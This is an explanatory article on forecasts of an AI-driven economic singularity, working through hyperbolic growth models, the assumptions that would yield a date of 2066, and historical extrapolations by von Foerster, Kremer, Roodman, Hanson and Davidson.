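# When might AI cause an economic singularity? Projected dates, including 2066, and the assumptions behind them

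## What an economic singularity is and how a model gives it a date

An economic singularity is a hypothetical point at which economic growth accelerates without limit. In most recent accounts, artificial intelligence causes this by taking over the work that people now do, including research. As output rises, the extra output pays for more machines and more research, and each round comes sooner than the last. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* quotes a 2021 definition by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, who described a boundary in information technology and AI "after which economic growth will rise rapidly".

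Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly, to mean a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. In some growth models, output becomes infinite at a specific date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Only models of this kind can be used to calculate a singularity year, such as 2066.

The technological singularity is a looser idea, that machine intelligence will grow beyond human control. It draws on I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Good's argument, which the philosopher Toby Ord takes up in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), does not address national income. In their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), the economists Trammell and Korinek mostly avoid the word "singularity" because it has several meanings in the literature.

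### Four events under one name

Readers often take a forecast of one of these events for a forecast of another, so it helps to separate them.

Human-level AI is an advance in computing, and it could arrive without changing the rate of economic growth. In a later version of the same survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) define artificial general intelligence as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. One reason growth might not change is price. Firms will build robots that can replace workers only once a robot costs less to rent than a worker costs to employ. Another reason is bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones stresses weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so hold back total output. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which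 matrix is worth inverting. Jones argues that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of these links.

AI researchers also seem to expect a gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median probability of explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence was 20%. Respondents who considered them the same event would have answered close to 100%.

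Much of the literature defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product, the output of all countries together, above 30% a year. Tom Davidson's 2021 study, which *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises, uses that figure. At 30% a year the world economy doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 35 years at 2%, which is roughly the pace at which technology has raised labour productivity in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues instead call growth explosive as soon as it becomes superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, whatever its level.

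The difference matters because growth can pass 30% and then hold steady. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which output grows 4.3% a year until robots become cheaper than workers, and 45% a year from then on. Hanson's economy is explosive by the 30% test, but it never reaches a singularity in either the loose or the strict sense because its growth rate stops rising.

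Trammell and Korinek distinguish two ways growth can keep accelerating. In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without bound, but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. (A later version of their work uses the terms double-exponential and hyperbolic growth instead.) For example, a robot population that doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third and so on is on a Type I path. One robot becomes 2, then 6, then 24, and nearly 40 million after ten years, but the number is finite in every year.

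Dating a Type I explosion therefore requires choosing a threshold growth rate, such as 30%, and finding the year when growth crosses it. For a Type II explosion, the model's equations determine the date.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The simplest model with a Type II explosion is a single equation:

dX/dt = gX^Φ

Here X is the size of the economy relative to today, so it starts at 1, and dX/dt is the amount the economy adds per year. The initial growth rate is g. The exponent Φ is the feedback strength, which measures how strongly a larger economy speeds up its own growth. Dividing both sides by X shows that the growth rate at any moment is gX^(Φ−1). As the economy grows, this rate falls if Φ − 1 is negative, stays constant if it is zero, and rises if it is positive.

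If Φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as the economy gets larger, though output keeps rising. At Φ = 0, for example, the economy adds the same absolute amount every year. If Φ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays at g whatever the economy's size, so output grows exponentially, X = e^(gt), like a savings account earning compound interest. If Φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and the path is hyperbolic.

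To find the date, put everything that involves X on one side, X^(−Φ) dX = g dt, and integrate from the start, where X = 1 and t = 0. For Φ above 1 this gives

X = [1 − (Φ−1)gt]^(−1/(Φ−1))

The bracket begins at 1 and shrinks at a steady pace. Because its exponent is negative, X goes to infinity as the bracket goes to zero, and that happens at

t = 1/((Φ−1)g)

If growth starts at 2% a year and Φ = 1.5, the singularity is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years away. The table compares this economy with two others that also start at 2%.

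| Years from start | Size if Φ = 0.5 | Size if Φ = 1 | Size if Φ = 1.5 | Growth rate if Φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 200% |

For the first quarter-century the three economies are hard to tell apart, and halfway to its singularity the hyperbolic one is still growing at only 4%. It passes the 30% threshold after about 93 years, at 225 times its starting size. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a hundred years. Trammell and Korinek give a simpler case with an exponent of 2, in which a technology doubles in one period, again in half a period, then in a quarter, and reaches its vertical asymptote at t = 2. The formula gives the same date, since the starting growth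 rate is 0.5 per period and 1/((2−1) × 0.5) = 2.

The time until the singularity is inversely proportional to both g and Φ − 1. Starting growth of 2.5% would shorten the hundred years to 80, and a Φ of 1.25 would lengthen them to 200. As Φ approaches 1, the time increases without limit.

Some work on AI research uses the same formula, with software quality in place of the size of the economy. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use an exponent of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, purely as an illustration, and get a singularity after 16.65 months. They also show how much the date depends on what "doubling time" means. The 16.65 months assume a starting growth rate that would double software quality in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. If the first doubling instead takes 4.5 months with acceleration included, the singularity comes after 19 months. If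 software quality starts out growing at a rate of 1/4.5, or 22%, per month, the singularity comes after 11.5 months.

A more basic worry about the equation is that it assumes feedback follows a power law. Ord considers the general rule dA/dt = f(A), where A is the capability of an AI system. A small step upwards takes time dA/f(A), so the time to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards, and a singularity exists only if that integral is finite. It is finite for any power of A above 1, but infinite for f(A) = A log(A). In that case A grows as a double exponential, which is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date, making it a Type I explosion. Ord admits that the zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth is narrow, and that growth seems unlikely to fall within it if one assumes a power law and asks only about the exponent. But that conclusion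 depends mostly on assuming a power law. Two curves could fit the same decades of accelerating growth about equally well even if only one of them reached infinity at a finite date.

### Terms that recur in the models

Full growth models replace Φ with several quantities that economists can try to measure.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input or task can replace another in production. If the relative price of an input falls by 1%, buyers use σ% more of it relative to other inputs. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because extra left shoes don't make more pairs. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and a growing share of total spending goes to whatever is scarce. Trammell and Korinek put σ between labour and machines at no more than 1 today, which is why adding machines has not been enough to sustain growth without better technology for the workers who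 use them.

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software rather than to workers. If a bakery has £300 left after paying for flour and power, and £200 goes to wages and £100 to the owner of the shop and ovens, its capital share is one third, about the historical figure for developed countries. The capital share affects feedback because the number of machines can grow with output, while the number of workers does not. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, automation raises the capital share from 33% to 95%, with land taking the other 5%, and multiplies the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

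Diminishing returns to research mean that each further advance needs more research effort than the last, just as sealing a house's draughts takes an afternoon but the next equal saving on heating may require a new roof. With a fixed number of researchers, technology could explode only if a particular exponent in the growth model exceeded 1. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate of −2.1 for that exponent, from Bloom and colleagues. This counts heavily against an explosion driven by a fixed number of human researchers. It is much less decisive if machines can do research, because the number of researchers could then grow with the economy. Growth theory has to work out when that growth would outweigh diminishing returns.

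Calibrating a model means choosing its parameters so that it reproduces selected facts about the past. A model that fits those facts can still predict the wrong date if conditions change, just as a walker who has covered four miles in two hours may arrive later than that pace implies if there is a hill ahead.

### What an infinite date means

Ord is not sure that anyone working on such models believes output will literally become infinite, and Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules out even exponential growth that lasts forever. Production needs land, energy and materials. The economics blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and adds that organisations and politics may be slow to change.

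In the later version of their paper, Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation in the near future would still bring a substantial period of accelerating growth before limits on natural resources slowed it down. They note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, a share that has not risen appreciably, and that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth.

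Time may be the tighter constraint. In the worked example with Φ = 1.5, an economy a million times its starting size has about five weeks left before the singularity, and its next doubling takes eleven days. That is too short a time to build as many factories as the economy already has. Ord's central argument is that a vertical asymptote requires the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes, to fall rapidly towards zero. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which any fixed delay between an improvement and its use, however short, prevents the infinity and makes growth double-exponential instead. A Type II explosion with a realistic delay is therefore a Type I explosion, and has no singularity date.

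So the date marks roughly when the model stops being valid, after a period of very fast growth. Ord compares it with singularities in physics, which point to a place where behaviour the model leaves out must already have taken over. A hyperbola can still describe growth well until close to that point, and because the curve is so steep there, output may grow enormously in a short time.

The date does not show how much of the fast growth would happen. In the worked example, if an energy shortage or a human task that is hard to automate ended the acceleration at 200 times today's output, the economy would never reach 30% growth, but the formula would still give year 100.

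When such a model includes chance, it gives a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. In Li and colleagues' version, improvements arrive at random times. Even if every parameter is known, uncertainty about the time remaining stays the same in percentage terms as the singularity approaches. If the feedback strength is also uncertain and may be arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even though a singularity is certain for every value above 1.

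## The date of 2066: its source and the assumptions that produce it

It is unclear who first gave 2066 as the date of an economic singularity, or which event they had in mind. The works most likely to contain the date give other years or none. This section therefore works out which assumptions would produce 2066, and how far the date moves if they are slightly wrong.

### Published dates near 2066

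*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), gives the published date nearest to 2066, "around 2060". It uses a growth model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation, calibrated to American data going back to 1950. In the March version of the paper, income becomes infinite around 2060 only if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry and no essential task always needs a person. If automation continues at the pace of private business as a whole, the feedback strength Φ is 0.95 in the baseline case and income does not become infinite.

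Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed with each revision. Their January slides for *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) have a Φ of 1.40 and starting growth of 1.4% a year, which puts infinite income 178 years away. In Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk they gave in February, full automation leads to infinite income in about two centuries. In Jones's slides from May, growth reaches 13% in the fast case, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor about a later version of the paper, dates that 13% to 2040, for which the March figure was 9.6%. Faster growth points to an explosion before 2060, so the revised fast case is an unlikely source for 2066.

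The draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) gives dates later than 2066. It dates a singularity to when growth passes 20% a year. Nordhaus extends the recent rise in the capital share and gets 2100, give or take 20 years. Extending the trend in the share of computers, software and similar assets in the capital stock gives a date more than a century away. He also runs a simulation that assumes technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and growth takes off after about 70 years. The simulation starts from an arbitrary year zero, but starting it in 2017 would give 2087. The abstract of the journal version, Nordhaus (2021), doesn't mention 2066 or any other date.

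Two other possible sources of the date fit less well. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's takeoff tracker assesses whether current data point to explosive growth but does not forecast when it would come. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) calculates a date for infinite machine intelligence rather than infinite output. With the paper's illustrative numbers, that date falls only about 12 years from the start.

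### What 2066 requires

As an illustration, suppose the economy is growing at 2% a year in 2026 and the feedback starts immediately. For a singularity to occur 40 years later, in 2066, the formula t = 1/((Φ−1)g) requires Φ − 1 = 1/(40 × 0.02) = 1.25, so Φ = 2.25.

This feedback is strong because each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. An economy growing at 2% today would grow at 4.8% after doubling in size and at 11% after quadrupling.

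In an interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up for Stanford's business school, Jones points out that income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, a roughly twentyfold increase with no lasting change in the growth rate. Running the 2066 curve backwards from today would give growth of only 0.4% in 1876 and 0.9% in 1976. Because the curve doesn't fit past American growth, it can't be an extrapolation of it. The illustration assumes that something changes around 2026, and that feedback which was previously absent or cancelled out by other forces takes over. Jones suggests that the feedback may have been cancelled out because ideas within any one technology get harder to find. On this view, electricity, engines and computers each kept growth from slowing down but didn't speed it up. He allows that AI might only do the same.

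The Φ required for 2066 is also slightly higher than the largest of the three values that Jones and Tonetti calculated in early 2026. If growth starts at today's rate of 2% in 2026, their value of 0.95 produces no singularity, 1.40 produces one in 2151, and 2.06 produces one in 2073. The 2.06 comes from their computer-industry case, which assumes that all machines improve like computers. Their own date for that case is earlier because they start growth at 4.2%.

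The table shows the date for other combinations of feedback and starting growth, always beginning in 2026.

| Starting growth | Φ = 1 or less | Φ = 1.5 | Φ = 2 | Φ = 2.25 | Φ = 2.5 | Φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | never | 2159 | 2093 | 2079 | 2070 | 2059 |
| 2% | never | 2126 | 2076 | **2066** | 2059 | 2051 |
| 3% | never | 2093 | 2059 | 2053 | 2048 | 2043 |

The starting growth rate depends on whether the model describes total output or income per person. Jones and Tonetti assume that income per person starts out growing at 2% and population at 1%, so total output grows at 3%. With the same Φ, the formula gives 2053 if the starting rate is for total output and 2066 if it is for income per person. The effect is bigger in the January slides because their Φ is lower. If their starting growth had been 2% instead of 1.4%, the wait would have been 125 years instead of 178.

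The date 2066 may refer to the year when growth passes some threshold rather than the year when output becomes infinite. On a hyperbolic path, the two are only a few years apart. If growth reached 30% in 2066, output would become infinite in 2069, and if growth reached Nordhaus's threshold of 20% in 2066, output would become infinite in 2070. The distinction matters only if growth levels off after passing the threshold, as it does in Hanson's model.

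### The growth path behind the date

On a hyperbolic path, the growth rate in any year is 1/((Φ−1) × years remaining), which is 0.8 divided by the years remaining when Φ = 2.25.

| Year | Years left | Growth rate | Output (2026 = 1) | Output if growth stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 40 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 2031 | 35 | 2.3% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2039 | 27 | 3% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2046 | 20 | 4% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
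| 2050 | 16 | 5% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 2058 | 8 | 10% | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 2063 | 2.7 | 30% | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| 2065 | 1 | 80% | 19 | 2.2 |

The growth rate doubles each time the time left before the singularity halves. The first halving takes 20 years and raises growth from 2% to 4%, a rate many countries have reached without AI. The next halving takes ten years, and the one after that takes five. Growth reaches 5% after 24 of the 40 years.

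This is why current data are of so little use in estimating the date. At the start, the growth rate rises by (Φ−1)g² a year, which is 0.08 percentage points on the path to 2051, 0.05 on the path to 2066, and 0.02 on the path to 2126. Growth in 2031 would be 2.5% if the singularity were due in 2051, 2.3% if in 2066, 2.1% if in 2126, and 2% if it were never going to happen. These rates span only 0.5 percentage points, and an ordinary recession changes a single year's growth by more than that.

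Detecting this acceleration in growth data could take two decades. Suppose that shocks unrelated to the trend typically push each year's growth up or down by one percentage point. After ten years, the slope of a fitted trend line would have a standard error of about 0.11 points a year. The actual acceleration over that decade would be about 0.07 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. After twenty years, the standard error would be about 0.04 and the acceleration 0.1, so the acceleration would probably be detectable, but by then it would be 2046, halfway to 2066. Other data might give an earlier warning, such as the capital share, which this one-equation model leaves out.

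In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found output growth around its historical average and no decisive evidence of a takeoff. Output growth would be about the same in the first years of a path to a singularity in 2066, so it can't yet distinguish that path from a future of steady 2% growth.

More complete models behave the same way. The January draft of Jones and Tonetti's (2026) *Past Automation and Future A.I.* projects output only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The draft models three futures. In the first, income becomes infinite. In the second, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks. The third lies between these two. Output per person looks much the same in all three for the first 75 years.

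Growth forecasts for particular years are more informative than today's data because they can be converted into a singularity date. On a hyperbolic path, 1 divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity, so growth rates for two different years are enough to calculate the date. For a singularity in 2066, this value starts at 50 in 2026, falls by 1.25 (Φ − 1) each year, and reaches 25 in 2046.

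Bayesian Investor, for example, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. If growth rose from 2% in 2026 to 30% in 2040, the line would fall from 50 to 3.3 in 14 years and reach zero in 2041, with a Φ of about 4.3. The blogger doesn't forecast a singularity in 2041, and expects energy and similar limits to hold growth back once human labour no longer does. But anyone who expects 30% growth in 2040 is assuming either far stronger feedback than the 2066 case needs or a sudden jump that the formula doesn't describe.

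The same conversion works reasonably well on the computer-industry case in the March paper. Growth there is 4.2% in 2020 and 9.6% in 2040, and the straight line through those two points ends in 2056, close to the paper's date of around 2060. (The May figures, 4.7% at the start and 13% in 2040, give about 2051.) Putting the paper's Φ of 2.06 and starting growth of 4.2% into the formula gives 2042, a much worse match, because for its first two decades the simulated economy accelerates as if Φ were about 1.7. Jones and Tonetti note that one might expect a quick explosion with Φ so far above 1, and they explain the slowness by weak links. So a Φ from a detailed model can't simply go into the one-line formula, which in this case puts the singularity almost two decades before the paper's date.

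### If the feedback starts late

The 2066 date assumes that the feedback starts in 2026. If growth stays at 2% for another ten years before it begins to feed on itself, the singularity comes in 2076, and a twenty-year delay moves it to 2086. For the singularity to still come in 2066, the feedback would have to be stronger, with Φ at 2.67 after a ten-year delay, 3.5 after twenty years and 6 after thirty.

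The date also depends on how growth changes during the delay. If growth has fallen to 1.5% by 2036, the singularity comes 53 years later, in 2089. If ordinary use of AI has raised growth to 3% by 2036, it comes 27 years later, in 2063, which is three years earlier than if the feedback had started in 2026 with growth at 2%.

Bayesian Investor thinks this starting point accounts for nearly all of the disagreement with Jones about growth. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general-purpose labour around the end of this decade, and reads Jones's slower calibration as putting that in the 2040s or later. The argument for the early date is that AI systems now learn across many tasks instead of one at a time, so the historical pace of automation is a poor guide. The blogger also points out that Jones and Tonetti measured that pace with data that mostly predate the latest systems.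 But the evidence for rapid progress comes mainly from benchmarks of cognitive work, and the blogger's claim that it carries over to physical work is a prediction. In the worked case, starting the feedback 10 to 15 years later delays the singularity by the same amount.

Kendiukhov's model is an extreme case in which almost all of the wait comes before feedback begins. AI improves exponentially for about ten years until it matches its human designers, then takes over its own design and reaches infinity in about two more. A tenfold error in how far machines lag behind people moves his date by only about five years. The strength of the feedback matters far more in a 40-year wait that consists entirely of feedback.

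### Why errors in Φ produce a long late tail

An error in the assumed start of the feedback shifts the date equally in either direction, but overestimating Φ shifts it more than underestimating Φ by the same amount, because the waiting time is proportional to 1/(Φ−1). If Φ is 3 rather than 2.25, the singularity comes in 2051, 15 years early. If Φ is 1.5, it comes in 2126, 60 years late. The dates are 2048 for a Φ of 3.25 and 2226 for a Φ of 1.25. If Φ is 3.5, the singularity comes in 2046, and if Φ is 1, it never comes.

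To turn this into probabilities, suppose that beliefs about Φ follow a bell curve centred on 2.25, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and that everything else in the illustration is certain. Half of the probability lies above 2.25, so 2066 is still the median date. The rest of the distribution is far from symmetric:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Singularity before 2049 | 10% |
| Singularity before 2054 | 25% |
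| Singularity before 2066 | 50% |
| Singularity before 2093 | 75% |
| Singularity before 2199 | 90% |
| No singularity at any date | 5% |

The most likely year is about 2053, well before the median. There is a 22% chance that the singularity has not arrived by 2100, including a 5% chance that it never does. As in Li and colleagues' model, the average wait is infinite even without the "never" cases.

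The probability of no singularity depends heavily on where the bell curve is centred. With the same standard deviation and a centre of 1.40, the value in the January slides, that probability is about 30% and the median date is 2151. Recent changes in the published estimates give some support for a standard deviation as wide as 0.75. Between January and March, Jones and Tonetti's figure for an economy that continues its historical pattern of automation fell from 1.40 to 0.95. The drop changed their baseline case from infinite income in 178 years to no explosion. A drop of the same size from 2.25 would move the singularity from 2066 to about 2088.

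## Extrapolating the long history of growth

The world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the very long run, although the 2066 curve doesn't fit the past 150 years of American growth. The earliest doublings of world output probably took thousands of years, while the latest took from 2000 to 2019. Several researchers have fitted a hyperbola to centuries or millennia of population or output and calculated the date at which the curve goes to infinity.

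They can find that date by testing trial dates on a graph. On a hyperbolic path, size is proportional to the number of years left before the singularity, raised to the power −1/(Φ−1), so the logarithm of size plotted against the logarithm of the years left forms a straight line. A researcher picks a trial date and makes this plot. If the date is right, the points lie on a straight line whose slope gives Φ; otherwise, the most recent points bend away from the line. The method does not require a theory of why growth accelerates, and its best-known result was not about AI.

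### The curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them. The best fit had a Φ of about 2, which means each doubling of the population doubled its growth rate. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the curve went to infinity in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years.

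Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), von Foerster's group argued that humans are unusual because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can grow faster. The group was warning about where unchecked growth would lead and didn't expect the population to become infinite. They recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

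The date has now passed. Ta Nea's *«Ημέρα της Κρίσεως» η 13η Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), a Greek newspaper report from that day, gives the world population as about 8.2 billion. The 1960 curve reaches that size in 2004 and 27 billion by the start of 2020.

The hyperbola went on matching the population for some 25 years after the growth rate peaked. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), by a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. The curve required growth of only 1.7% in 1968, but 3% by 1994. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the curve required, the population had a lead that took decades to disappear. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician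 Willms, finds the population still ahead in 1994, while IBTimes UK has it falling behind from about 1993.

The margin of 5.5 years did not account for this, because it measured only how precisely the 24 estimates fixed the date if the equation continued to hold. The date was also less certain than the margin implied. In *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, a different exponent also gives a reasonably good fit by eye and suggests a singularity around 2100.

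### More people, more ideas

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the acceleration, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. More people have more ideas, those ideas lead to techniques that produce more food, and more food supports more people. Ideas are powerful in this loop because sharing them doesn't use them up. Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at the same time. Roodman writes that for most of history, better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to larger populations but did little for living standards.

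In Roodman's worked example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, investment adds to every input an amount equal to current output. In the first generation, each input doubles from 1 to 2. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, each input grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. A generation later, output is 1,764. If technology had stayed at its starting level, output would have gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

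Kremer tested the idea on five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that the regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population around 10,000 BCE, a match with a 1 in 120 probability of occurring by chance. But Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which would explain part of the ranking regardless of population.

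The loop broke in developed countries around 1880. Until then, extra output had meant more surviving children, but afterward families had fewer children as they grew richer, a change called the demographic transition. More ideas still led to more output, but that output made people richer instead of more numerous. In the leading economies, growth in income per person stopped accelerating at about the same time and has been roughly constant since 1900.

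The timing fits, but something else could have ended the acceleration. For example, ideas may have become harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson concluded that falling birth rates were probably the main cause. In the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output, even with the steep diminishing returns to research that economists have measured. In the same models, the fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration even if research had stayed easier. He remains uncertain, and he has reason to be, because models that assume the population loop are not independent evidence for it.

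If Davidson is right about the cause, AI could restore the feedback loop. If machines could do any human job at lower cost, firms could use their output to buy more of these machines, much as extra food once supported more people. More ideas would lead to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas.

If growth accelerated only while higher output could increase the workforce, the failure of the 1960 forecast is no evidence against a future explosion in growth, because that feedback was already breaking down. But for the same reason, a curve fitted to the past can't predict when an explosion would happen. The date would depend on when machines can replace workers, which can't be inferred from population and output data.

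### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman fitted his model to gross world product rather than population because he considers output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. The technical version of his study, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), tests the reasonable expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century.

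His main data series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Output starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so the older output figures are largely population estimates converted to dollars. They are also sparse, with 5,000 years between the first two points compared with nine years between the last two.

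A hyperbola that fits this series very well goes to infinity in 2047. Output on the fitted curve is $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level, and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. The 2037 and 2046 figures imply a Φ of about 1.56, below the 2.25 in the 2066 illustration.

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and the fall of empires. In an economy where output feeds further growth, such shocks have lasting effects because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Roodman therefore added randomness using stochastic calculus, which financial economists use to price options. The method also suited his unevenly spaced data. He hoped that, with randomness included, infinite output would turn out to be possible but not inevitable.

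He ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE thousands of times. In one run, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion year is 1527, so the real world is behind the median run. When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019 instead, the median moved to 2047, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 years either way. The estimated probability that output never explodes was about 1 in 10^69.

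That last number is a probability within Roodman's model, not about the real world. Roodman states that his calculation covers random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. Von Foerster's margin of error also left out uncertainty about structure. The 16 years describe uncertainty about the median explosion date, not a range that contains 95% of possible dates.

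Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the runs that start in 10,000 BCE, but this is a weaker test because Roodman had already fitted the model to the whole series. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to data before a given date and compared the next observation with its forecasts. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if the industrial revolution had been an ordinary fluctuation.

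Since 1990 the model has erred in the other direction, with forecasts that were too high. According to Davidson, the observations for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 all fall between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's forecasts. None of these misses is extraordinary on its own, but there have been four in a row. The model's forecasts of income per person in France are also too high, with every observation after 1870 below the median forecast.

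The model also fails on very early history. When Roodman fitted it to data going back a million years, it gave a 98% chance that humanity would eventually die out. He argues that the model shouldn't apply before people had language, because until then inventions could spread little faster than their inventors' descendants. This defence is sensible, but it implies that the way growth works has changed at least once.

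Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard singularities of this kind as signs of "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime". That change can be for the worse. When Roodman added natural resources to a version of his model without randomness, output still took off, but the boom used up the resources and output collapsed. He considers both explosion and collapse possible, and concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable.

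### A series of jumps

Growth may have accelerated in a few jumps rather than along a smooth curve. In a paper from 2000, Robin Hanson described history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own steady exponential rate. Farming began to replace hunting and gathering around 10,000 BCE, and industry began to replace farming around 1700. From the timing and size of these jumps, Hanson tentatively predicted another by 2100, after which world output would double every two weeks or less.

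Doubling every two weeks would multiply output about 67 million times in a year. But as in Hanson's robot model, the growth rate would then stay constant, so there would be no singularity. In his preferred model, growth would also rise to about 12% without any new mode, because the transition to the industrial mode is still incomplete.

Davidson doubts that anyone can predict the next jump from two or three earlier ones, and he is surely right that no one can predict its date that way. A pattern with so few examples could be a coincidence. But he also thinks that anyone who sees past growth as a series of jumps can't rule out another. Few people in 1600 could have described the industrial revolution in advance, so the lack of an obvious cause today isn't strong evidence that no jump is coming.

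The researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed a version with a single slow transition. On this view, growth was low and roughly constant from about 5000 BCE until 1500, then rose over the next four centuries to its modern rate. The ancient data are poor enough to allow this, and Roodman's large errors for the nineteenth century support it. Davidson still thinks the population loop played an important part, citing Kremer's five regions as evidence. But if Garfinkel is right, there was no smooth acceleration to extrapolate, and the 2047 date comes from fitting a hyperbola to a single transition between two growth rates.

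### How far the date moves

Davidson tested how much the extrapolated date depends on the data and on how the model uses them. He reported the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, which in Roodman's model comes a few years before output becomes infinite.

| Version of the extrapolation | When growth passes 30% |
|---|---|
| Roodman's model, data from 10,000 BCE | Median 2043; 80% range 2034 to 2065 |
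| Same, with data points at the top or bottom of their uncertainty ranges | Median moves by less than 5 years |
| Same, using output per person or income in leading economies | A few decades later, but before 2100 |
| Data from 1300 onwards only | More likely than not by 2100 |
| Data from 1600 or 1800 onwards only | Eventually, but not reliably by 2100 |
| Data from 1950 onwards only | Typically never |
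| Future growth tied to the current rate | Median 2082; 80% range 2035 to 2870 |
| Tied to the current rate, with less weight on old data | Median 2093; 15% chance of never |

Errors in the ancient data barely change the projected date. Nobody doubts that growth in ancient times was far below 3%, and any hyperbola that starts near zero and passes through modern output has to bend upwards at about the same time. The date could still be unreliable, because better ancient data might show that growth was constant for 6,000 years, which would remove the reason for fitting a hyperbola.

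The starting year matters much more. The later the data begin, the more the steady growth of recent decades counts, and the later the projected explosion comes. With data from 1950 onwards, the fitted growth rate usually falls over time and output levels off. Whether growth seems to be accelerating therefore depends largely on how much history one considers relevant. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which reviewed the same evidence, found it unclear whether to focus on the long acceleration or the recent stagnation.

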